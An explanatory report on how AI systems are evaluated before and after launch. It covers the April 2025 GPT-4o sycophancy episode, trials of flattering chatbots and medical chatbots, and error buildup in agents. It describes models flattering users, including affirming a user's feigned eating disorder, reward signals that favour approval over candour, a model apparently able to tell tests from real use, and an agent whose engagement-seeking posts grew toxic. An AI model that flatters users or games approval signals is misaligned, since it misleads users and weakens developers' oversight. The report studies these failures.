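The invented platform could have discovered its 4% removal rate before launch by running the new classifier on a random sample of what people see, without acting on the results. Reviewers would also have labelled every item, including those the classifier did not flag. If the classifier flagged only two of the 50 or so views of hate speech in a sample of 100,000, the platform could be fairly confident that the classifier's recall was below about 14%. At 30 seconds per item, the labelling would take some 830 hours.

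Tracking prevalence precisely costs more. To estimate a small prevalence p to within a fraction r of its value, with 95% confidence, the platform needs a sample of about

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2}{r^2\,p}.$$

Measuring a prevalence of 0.05% to within 10% of its value requires reviewing about 770,000 views, which takes about 6,400 hours. Doing this separately in 50 languages every quarter would keep about 640 reviewers busy full time. Meta, which had more than 35,000 people working on safety and security in 2020, could staff this, but a small platform could not. Sampling more heavily from posts that the classifier flags as suspicious would reduce the work, but if the classifier misses most hate speech, most of it would be among the posts the platform sampled lightly.

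A larger sample doesn't correct reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers wrongly label one harmless view in 1,000 as hateful, a true prevalence of 0.05% will appear as about 0.15%. Having a second reviewer check every item labelled hateful would remove most of these errors with little extra work, because there are few such items. Finding the hateful posts that the first reviewer missed would require rechecking the rest of the sample too.

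In March 2026 Meta announced that AI tools would help measure prevalence, starting with its next reports. This could make large samples much cheaper to label. But if the AI that labels the sample misses the same coded hate speech as the AI that removes posts, the prevalence figure will leave it out too. In the next report, the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta credits language models with closing gaps in enforcement, but the change in measurement may also have contributed to the fall. Meta could check by having people label a random part of the same sample without seeing the AI's labels.

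## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 that passed its tests and flattered users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT. Three days later, the company began withdrawing the update because the chatbot had become *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The update had done well in OpenAI's tests, and the users who tried it before launch liked it. But their approval was a poor check because OpenAI had also trained the model on users' approval. Meta's use of AI to measure prevalence carries a similar risk.

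### What OpenAI tested

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates a model. Engineers train an existing model on examples of good answers, then use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer.

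The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The journalists Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025). They report that OpenAI made many candidate versions of the update and gave the best few to a small share of users in an *A/B test*, a live comparison of versions.

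| Check | What it covered | Result for the update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Among the best candidates |
| A/B test | Thumbs up and down, preferences between replies, and usage | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |
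| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some thought it seemed slightly "off" |

None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged it. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

The two accounts differ on how clearly the testers warned OpenAI. OpenAI says the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI admits it knew of an objection and launched anyway because of positive signals from users.

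### Four days in use

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24. Users soon complained of absurd praise. When one asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, reports that another user pretended to have an eating disorder and received affirmations celebrating hunger. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the chatbot's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

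That previous version, from late March, was also too flattering. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot sycophantic. The company kept the March version because it didn't want to lose gains in maths, science and coding.

In its two accounts, OpenAI did not report how often the model flattered users before or after the update, or how often people clicked thumbs-up after launch. The evidence of failure is therefore mostly complaints and the company's own judgement. Most of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users may still have liked the update, as the A/B test predicted. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, and an average over a test group can hide a minority who strongly dislike a change.

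### Approval as both reward and test

An invented example shows how a new reward signal can suddenly change a model's behaviour. Suppose that a user asks about a bad business plan and the model can reply candidly or flatteringly. The main reward signal, P, gives the candid reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.7. The approval signal, A, gives them 0.6 and 0.8, because users click thumbs-up more often when the model praises their plan. If approval has weight w, the total reward is

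$$R = (1-w)\,P + w\,A.$$

The candid reply scores 0.75 to the flattering reply's 0.725 when w = 0.25, but 0.72 to 0.74 when w = 0.4. Training therefore switches from favouring candour to favouring flattery when w passes one-third. An engineer who tested several small changes separately could find that none of them pushed w past one-third, even though together they did.

Users then judge the result in an A/B test. They approve of the flattering version 80% of the time and the candid one 60% of the time, so the flattering version wins. A larger test would only make the company more confident in the wrong choice. Because the company measures quality by user approval in both training and testing, the test can catch a model that users dislike but not one that wins their approval through flattery.

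There is evidence that this can happen with clicks from real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes models trained to earn more "Love" reactions from a chatbot's users. In a live A/B test, a moderate version raised the rate of these reactions by 9.7% and an aggressive version raised it by 28%, with the largest gains in role-playing, companionship and relationship support. The aggressive version also began ending conversations unnecessarily.

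*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations for signs that a chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Conversations with moderate or severe signs received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. Some of those users may have been getting support they valued, so their approval wasn't necessarily a mistake. But a developer who trained on those ratings would reward the model for similar conversations.

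### Why this was not a slow feedback loop

The April episode shows that OpenAI had no measurement of flattery and relied on users' immediate reactions. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its earlier and shorter account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The episode is not evidence of a feedback loop in which flattered users come to expect flattery, reward it more and so make the next model worse. Users complained within days, too soon for the update to have changed their tastes and for OpenAI to have trained another model on their new clicks.

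The update also can't explain most of the serious harm that people have linked to ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with it, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. Some of these conversations began before the April update, and many users spent weeks or months with other versions. The list of cases has no comparison group, so it can't show how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway.

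Even a well-designed A/B test could easily miss such rare events. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be about seven people in a test group of 10,000. If a new version doubled the rate, the test would need roughly 34,000 people on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Someone would also have to check the conversations for these signs, because a user in a delusional state may well click thumbs-up.

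### What flattery does to users

Researchers have since tested flattering chatbots in randomised experiments. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives in an eight-round chat. Those who talked to a flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who talked to a critical version, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. An earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who talked to the flattering chatbot rated its replies 9% higher in quality and their own likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

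The critical chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so part of the difference could come from criticism making people doubt themselves. The study also measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologised or came back.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used a neutral chatbot for comparison and followed people for longer. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

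| Outcome, flattering compared with neutral | Result |
|---|---|
| Preference for close friends and family over the chatbot as a source of advice | 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | 5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7 |
| Time spent with other people | No detectable difference |
| Feeling understood by other people | No detectable difference |
| Mood | No detectable difference |

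Both detectable effects were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The researchers also chose situations in which uncritical support could do harm, which made an effect easier to find. The trial is still the best evidence here that flattery can gradually change users, as a slow loop would require. It didn't test the whole loop, because nobody trained a new model on the participants' reactions.

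In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles for three turns each. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, show how a more accurate model can score worse in a short comparison. They gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions and had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one of the four versions. In a separate test, where a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first ended up right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the default version. Yet participants were less satisfied with the accuracy-first version (3.76 out of 5, compared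 with 4.41 for the default) and trusted it less.

Participants did not rate the deliberately flattering versions significantly higher than the default, which already agreed with users' stated views at least 70% of the time. With only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a modest difference. The instructions may also have made the accurate version sound colder, so it's unclear how much people disliked its disagreement rather than its tone. In a second study, 198 people got feedback from the same versions on emails they had written, and the final emails were about equally good across versions.

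### Flattery in the models of 2026

After the April episode, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat personality, deception and reliability problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates.

GPT-4o scores 14.5 on a sycophancy test listed in Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, where lower is better, and two GPT-5 models score 5.2 and 4. That is a large improvement, but newer models still flatter users a great deal on other measures. Klem and Peters (2026) collected 57,000 replies for *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*. The replies came from four models in use in 2026, none of them the newest flagship. Most of the prompts came from a Reddit forum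 where people ask whether they were at fault in a conflict.

When the forum had judged a poster to be at fault, an AI judge recorded whether the chatbot validated the poster, softened its criticism or accepted the poster's account. The researchers also gave the chatbots both sides of other conflicts and counted how often they told each side that it was not at fault. The table combines all four measures.

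| Model | Sycophancy through developer access | Sycophancy in the consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

Some of this is ordinary tact, so the right rate isn't zero. But the differences between the columns are a problem for testing. Researchers usually test models through developer access because it is easier to automate, while the public mostly uses apps, which can add standing instructions and other features. For three of the four models, testing through developer access would understate how much the app flatters users.

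### Whether the proposed remedies would work

A dedicated flattery test would probably have caught the April update, since users noticed the problem almost immediately. It might not have caught the March version, particularly if OpenAI had only limited how much more flattering each update could be than the last. Flattery could then increase a little with every release, which a fixed limit on its overall level would prevent.

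How sycophantic a model appears also depends on the test. Klem and Peters note that one benchmark ranked Google's Gemini the most sycophantic of a group of models and another ranked it the least, because one mainly counts agreement about facts and the other counts protecting the user's self-image. A developer that counted only validation would also have missed the difference between the mildly and strongly flattering versions in Naveed and Fain's tests. Each validated users about 94% of the time, but under pressure the mild version was right in 44.7% of cases and the strong one in only 8.7%.

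Training a model against flattery can make it too harsh. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than the previous version, but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. The model also appears largely able to distinguish tests from real use, though Anthropic has so far found that this ability has only modest effects on its behaviour. Developers should therefore test for excessive harshness as well as flattery, run the tests in the actual app, and make the prompts realistic, for example by replaying past conversations with the new model.

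Expert testers with the power to block a launch could have stopped the April update. It is hard to know how often they would also block a good update, because OpenAI hasn't said how many earlier models seemed "off" to somebody and then caused no trouble. Letting testers delay a launch until the company has measured the behaviour they are worried about seems a reasonable compromise. In April, that would have meant running a sycophancy test. OpenAI could also record every objection and later check which ones were right.

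A company has to keep such a rule even under commercial pressure. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some users found GPT-5 cold after its launch in August 2025. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

Of the three remedies, only longer trials could detect gradual changes in users, but they need to measure the right things. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction might not help much. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, people kept rating the flattering chatbot as more helpful and felt increasingly understood by it. Return visits have the same weakness. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that people who used companion chatbots more intensively were more likely to still be using them at a follow-up survey,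 but it also linked sustained use to lower well-being. The study is observational, so lonelier people may simply have used the chatbots more. Either way, a high return rate doesn't show that a chatbot is good for its users.

A better trial would randomly assign people to the old or new version and later ask them about their lives outside the chatbot, such as whether they had made up after an argument or regretted a decision. About 400 people per version would usually be enough to detect effects as large as those in the three-week trial. OpenAI released five major GPT-4o updates in about a year, so a three-week trial of each would have been practical. Detecting harm that takes a year to develop would require a continuing study that kept some users on an older version for comparison. The company would also have to decide beforehand how large a decline in these outcomes would stop a launch,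 because the same trial might well show people using the new version more.

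## Medical chatbots that answer well alone and help patients less

People who feel ill have to describe their symptoms to a chatbot and then act on its reply. The usual tests of medical knowledge leave out both steps, so a chatbot can do well on them and still fail its users. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a paper on testing medical chatbots, cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider.

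### The Oxford experiment

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested the same chatbots with and without human users. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student getting a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right level of care for each. The options were self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

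The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly web search or the health service's website. Participants imagined having the symptoms in a scenario, chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. The conditions counted as correct if at least one was on the doctors' lists. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

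| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Average of the models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | 47% | About 43% |

The control group's percentages come from heise online's article *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* and are consistent with the published paper, in which the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

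Accuracy at naming a condition fell from 94.9% for the models alone to under 34.5% for people using them. Choosing the right level of care probably matters more to a patient's safety. The models alone did that correctly only 56.3% of the time, and people using them scored about 12 points lower, roughly the same as the control group. With 600 responses per group, the study would usually have detected a difference of eight points, so a smaller benefit or harm is still possible.

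The participants were not ill, either. Someone in pain might describe their symptoms more fully, or panic and describe them worse. The experiment is therefore still a pre-deployment evaluation, though much more realistic than questioning the model alone.

### Where the information went missing

The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. On average, they identified one in about 95 of every 100 cases when working alone and in 69 when a person described the symptoms. Participants' final answers included one in at most about 34. The losses compounded over two steps, as the conversation kept roughly 72% of the correct answers and participants used about half of those in their final answers. (The split is approximate because participants could also name conditions the chatbot had not mentioned.) Fixing only the first step would not have been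 enough, since half of 95 is about 48, which is no better than the control group.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

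Participants also had trouble judging the suggestions. The chatbots offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, slightly better than if they had picked at random from the chatbot's suggestions.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between what a patient says and the tidy written case that a benchmark supplies. Doctors close this gap by taking a history. The paper cites a classic study of 80 outpatients in which the diagnosis made from the referral letter and history alone matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. One extra fact can change the right advice. In an example from *CARE-Bench*, a complaint might need only self-care if the patient had skipped a meal and recovered quickly, but weakness on one side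 of the body would make it an emergency.

### Exam questions and simulated patients as substitutes

Recruiting people is slower than running a benchmark, so Bean and colleagues checked whether two quicker tests would have predicted their results. One used 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. Three models and ten scenarios gave 30 pairs of scores. The exam score was higher than the participants' score for naming conditions in all 30, and higher than their score for level of care in 26. In some pairs, the model scored above 80% on the exam questions while participants scored below 20%. Exam scores and participants' scores were largely uncorrelated, so a developer could not predict how people would do by subtracting a fixed amount from the exam score.

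The other substitute was a simulated patient. In a total of 300 conversations, the researchers gave GPT-4o a scenario, told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, and had it consult each chatbot. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, which made the chatbots look considerably more helpful than they were.

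Simulated patients were also poor at showing which scenarios would cause trouble. If simulation worked perfectly, whenever simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another, real people would too, giving a slope of 1. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for level of care and about zero or slightly negative for naming conditions. Simulated patients were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations, all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one.

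One model following one set of instructions was unlikely to vary as much as a thousand people do. Some of the real participants asked only narrow questions ("Could this be related to stress?"), and one deliberately withheld a symptom to test the chatbot. The researchers have published their data, so developers could try to build simulated patients that leave out the same kinds of details as real people. They would still need new results from real people to know whether the simulations were accurate.

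### Trials with newer systems

The Oxford data are from August to October 2024, and all three models are long outdated. Breda, Yousif and colleagues, who work mostly at Google, report the closest newer trial in *SymptomAI* (2026). Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 users of the Fitbit app described real symptoms to one of five chatbot designs, assigned at random. One design let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked follow-up questions before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. All five ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was no longer a new model by then.

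Some participants later reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider, and the researchers checked whether it was among the chatbot's top five diagnoses. The four designs in which the chatbot interviewed the user were about 28% more accurate on average than the one in which the user led. Accuracy did not clearly differ between asking standard medical-school questions (78%) and letting the chatbot choose its own (72%).

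Interviewing therefore recovers some of the information that users leave out. But Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list, not what the user concluded from it, and a user given a list of five still has to choose. Their study also had no group without a chatbot. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports on a smaller clinic study in which no supervising physician had to stop a conversation on preset safety grounds, but that study had no comparison group.

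Users with medical training can diagnose much more accurately with a language model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model gave the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. Medical students know which details matter and can reject an implausible suggestion, so this result is weak evidence of how much patients would benefit.

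Newer systems still misjudge urgency when tested without users. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) used cases written by clinicians to test ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. The system recognised classic emergencies such as stroke but recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies overall. Such figures depend partly on how the questions are asked. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored 63.6% in a constrained format and 70.1% with more natural prompts.

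The gap has probably narrowed where chatbots interview their users. It remains unclear whether the public now makes better decisions with a chatbot than without one.

### A tool for clinicians in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's supervised internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to read the officer's notes during the visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and a red pop-up for a serious one. The officer has to acknowledge a red alert but can overrule it. The officer doesn't need to think of a question to ask, and the notes come from someone who has examined the patient. But the officer can still ignore good advice, as the Oxford participants did.

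*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a random half of the officers in each clinic. Doctors who did not know which officers had it then rated the records of 5,666 visits. In the main period, from March, officers with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking histories, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. These figures imply diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%.

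Officers had to click to open an earlier version of the tool, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. The new version ran automatically, but it responded too slowly to be useful when many officers were working at once. Testing had missed this problem, and Penda rewrote the code to get the average response time under three seconds.

Officers also ignored many alerts. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved and, for comparison, ran the tool in the background for officers who couldn't see its alerts. At first the rate was 35–40% in both groups. Penda then appointed respected colleagues to promote the tool, coached officers individually and showed them how they ranked against their peers. The rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. Treatment errors had fallen by only 4.3% in the first month, which could be due to chance.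 The coaching probably caused much of the later improvement, but the technical fixes came at about the same time.

These error rates have a weakness, because the doctors judged written records. An alert that prompted an officer to write down a question she had already asked would improve the record without improving care. When GPT-4.1 did the rating, it found a 22% fall in treatment errors, compared with the 13% the doctors found, which is a reason not to let a similar model grade the tool's work. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

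Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose officer had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

### What the later trial found

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reported a larger trial of patient outcomes. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome, chosen beforehand, was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

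Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. This comparison needs adjusting because the groups were unevenly spread. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the tool's favour, but the plausible range ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial did not establish a benefit. The researchers estimated a likely effect of between 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients and one more.

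As in the earlier study, the notes improved. Expert reviewers were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used the tool. They also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed it fully in only about 20% of those cases and partly in 57%. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so its results are closer to what a clinic could expect from simply installing it.

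### Deciding which outcome counts

NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) leads with clinicians' improved decisions, while the abstract of the paper on the same trial emphasises that treatment failure did not fall. Readers can weigh these claims because Agweyu and colleagues named the main outcome in advance. Otherwise, a developer could measure twenty things and publicise whichever improved. If the tool had no effect and the measures were independent, at least one of the twenty would still show a statistically significant difference about 64% of the time.

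A meaningful outcome can be hard to measure because it is rare. To detect a fall in a failure rate from p₁ to p₂, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of success, a trial needs about

$$n \approx 7.84\,D\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

patients in each group. D allows for the fact that patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, and the Kenyan trial assumed it was 1.5. The researchers had planned for a fall from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5%, close to the effect they estimated, would take about 16,000 patients in each group. For hospital admissions and deaths, they report that the total could exceed 100,000.

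Even a well-chosen outcome measure doesn't capture everything. An officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. If that child had gone home undiagnosed and seemed well for two weeks, the trial might have recorded no failure.

The natural outcome to measure for a chatbot used by the public is whether people reach the right level of care in time. A developer should count missed emergencies separately from needless visits, since a chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would miss no emergencies. Users' ratings of helpfulness are a poor substitute, because people also like flattering answers. The self-diagnosis studies reviewed in *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* largely measured what people intended to do rather than whether they sought care.

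### Cost, speed and models that go out of date

Adam Mahdi, one of the Oxford researchers, compares testing with real users to the clinical trials required for new medicines (University of Oxford, 2026). Developers could fairly object that trials that follow patients are expensive and slow. At the Kenyan trial's rate, enrolling 32,000 patients would take about nine months.

Cost and time are weak objections to the Oxford design. Paying 1,298 participants £2.25 each cost about £2,900, and data collection took less than eight weeks. Doctors' time and the researchers' salaries would add much more, but a company that can train a large language model can afford them. Most of the delay came afterwards, and a developer testing its own product would not have to wait for a journal. Bean and colleagues submitted their paper in May 2025, and it appeared in February 2026, nearly 16 months after the last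 participant had finished.

New models make old results less useful, so trials of GPT-4o may be a poor guide to its successors. OpenAI reports that its models' scores on HealthBench, its health benchmark, doubled between GPT-4o and o3, which was not yet available when Penda began its study. The trials' findings about people should stay useful for longer, because patients will still leave out symptoms unless someone asks, and busy clinicians will still dismiss alerts, however capable the model is.

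A developer could keep a set of unpublished scenarios and repeat the Oxford experiment before each major release, with a new control group each time because web search changes too. It could reserve longer trials for the product as a whole and allow the model to be updated during the trial. Such a trial would measure the service patients receive over those months, although it could not separate the effects of different model versions.

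## AI agents tested alone and used in long runs and teams

An *AI agent* is a language model that takes actions such as editing files, running code or sending messages. It may take hundreds of steps on one task, sometimes alongside other agents, while a conversation with a medical chatbot usually lasts a few turns. Many tests still score a single reply, or one agent working alone.

### Errors over many steps

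If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent and never corrected, it completes t steps without error with probability pᵗ. At 99% accuracy, it completes 100 steps 37% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the number of steps H at which the chance of success falls to s:

$$H_s(p) \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

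At a 50% success rate, an agent that is 99% accurate per step can complete tasks of about 69 steps, and one that is 99.9% accurate can complete tasks of about 690. The second agent would score less than one percentage point higher on a test of single steps, yet it could complete tasks ten times as long.

Real agents can do better or worse than this calculation predicts. If an agent catches and repairs half its mistakes, its error rate falls to 0.5% per step and it completes 100 steps 61% of the time. But one mistake can also cause others, which makes the agent less likely to finish.

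Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best model in the main experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without error. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have had an 86% chance.

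The researchers then planted errors in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Accuracy also fell somewhat when the record was entirely correct, so length alone caused part of the decline. Larger models were no less affected by earlier errors, but "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before answering, were not. Most leading models now work this way, so this problem is probably smaller than it was in 2025.

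Thinking doesn't restore information that an agent has deleted from a file. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured such damage in 52 kinds of document, including accounting ledgers and recipes. They asked a model to make an edit, such as splitting a ledger by type of expense, and then asked it in a new session to reverse the edit, which should restore the original. The table shows how closely the document matched the original after one pair of edits and after ten. The last column shows how closely it would have matched after ten if every pair had done as much damage as the first.

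| Model | After 2 edits | After 20 edits | If the first loss had repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 56% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 64.1% | 39% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 48.3% | 41% |

The damage built up, but more slowly than it would have if each pair of edits had caused the same percentage loss as the first. Averaging across documents may explain part of this. If half the documents lose nothing and the other half lose 10% with each pair of edits, on average 95% remains after one pair and 67% after ten, whereas a 5% loss repeated ten times would leave 60%. The documents did differ greatly, and 17 of the 19 models handled Python code without loss.

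The top three models on the two-edit test were also the top three at the end, but GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored about the same on the test and finished 16 points apart. A person who checked the document between edits could catch some of the damage, so the losses should be smaller in supervised work.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

People often leave out details at first, as many participants did in the Oxford experiment with medical chatbots. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how this affects 15 models. They split 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces, covering six kinds of task such as coding and maths. A language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

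In one maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but two melt every 15 minutes. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. If the model answers before the user mentions melting, it will probably say three hours. The researchers found that models often answered too early, made assumptions about the missing details, and then relied too heavily on their first answer.

Models performed an average of 39% worse when they received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. Rewording the instruction into pieces caused little of the drop, since models kept about 95% of their original performance when they received all the pieces in a single message.

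Laban, Hayashi and colleagues ran each conversation ten times to find out how much of the drop came from unreliability. They compared a model's good runs (the 90th percentile of its scores) with its bad runs (the 10th percentile). Across models, the good-run score fell by 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs grew by 112%. GPT-4.1's good-run score fell from 82 to 71, but its bad-run score fell from 68 to 24.

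This split is less informative than it looks, because four of the six tasks are scored only as right or wrong. A model that solves a problem in 95% of runs has almost no gap between its good and bad runs. If its success rate falls to 70%, its good-run score stays at 100, but the gap usually grows to 100 points. The result shows that models could still solve most of the problems some of the time, but it doesn't show that they had become unreliable in some separate way.

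Repeating all the earlier pieces at every turn recovered only 15–20% of the loss. In the conference version of the paper, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) add that warning the model to expect incomplete instructions improved performance by about 1%. They recommend asking the model to gather all the requirements into one message, then using that message to start a new conversation.

Newer models do somewhat better. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team found that models from GPT-5 onward lost 33%, and some lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. Training can help too. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, Li et al. (2026) raised performance from 62.6% to 75.1% by rewarding models for withholding an answer when they lacked information.

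None of these figures estimates the loss in ordinary conversations. Real users may change their minds, which would make the task harder, but they may also notice a wrong assumption and correct it.

### When an agent's output comes back as input

In both of Laban's studies, the researchers wrote the instructions in advance. Outside a test, an agent's actions can change what it sees next. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that writes social media posts to attract engagement. It uses people's responses to earlier posts to write more engaging ones. The posts also become more toxic, although nobody asked for that.

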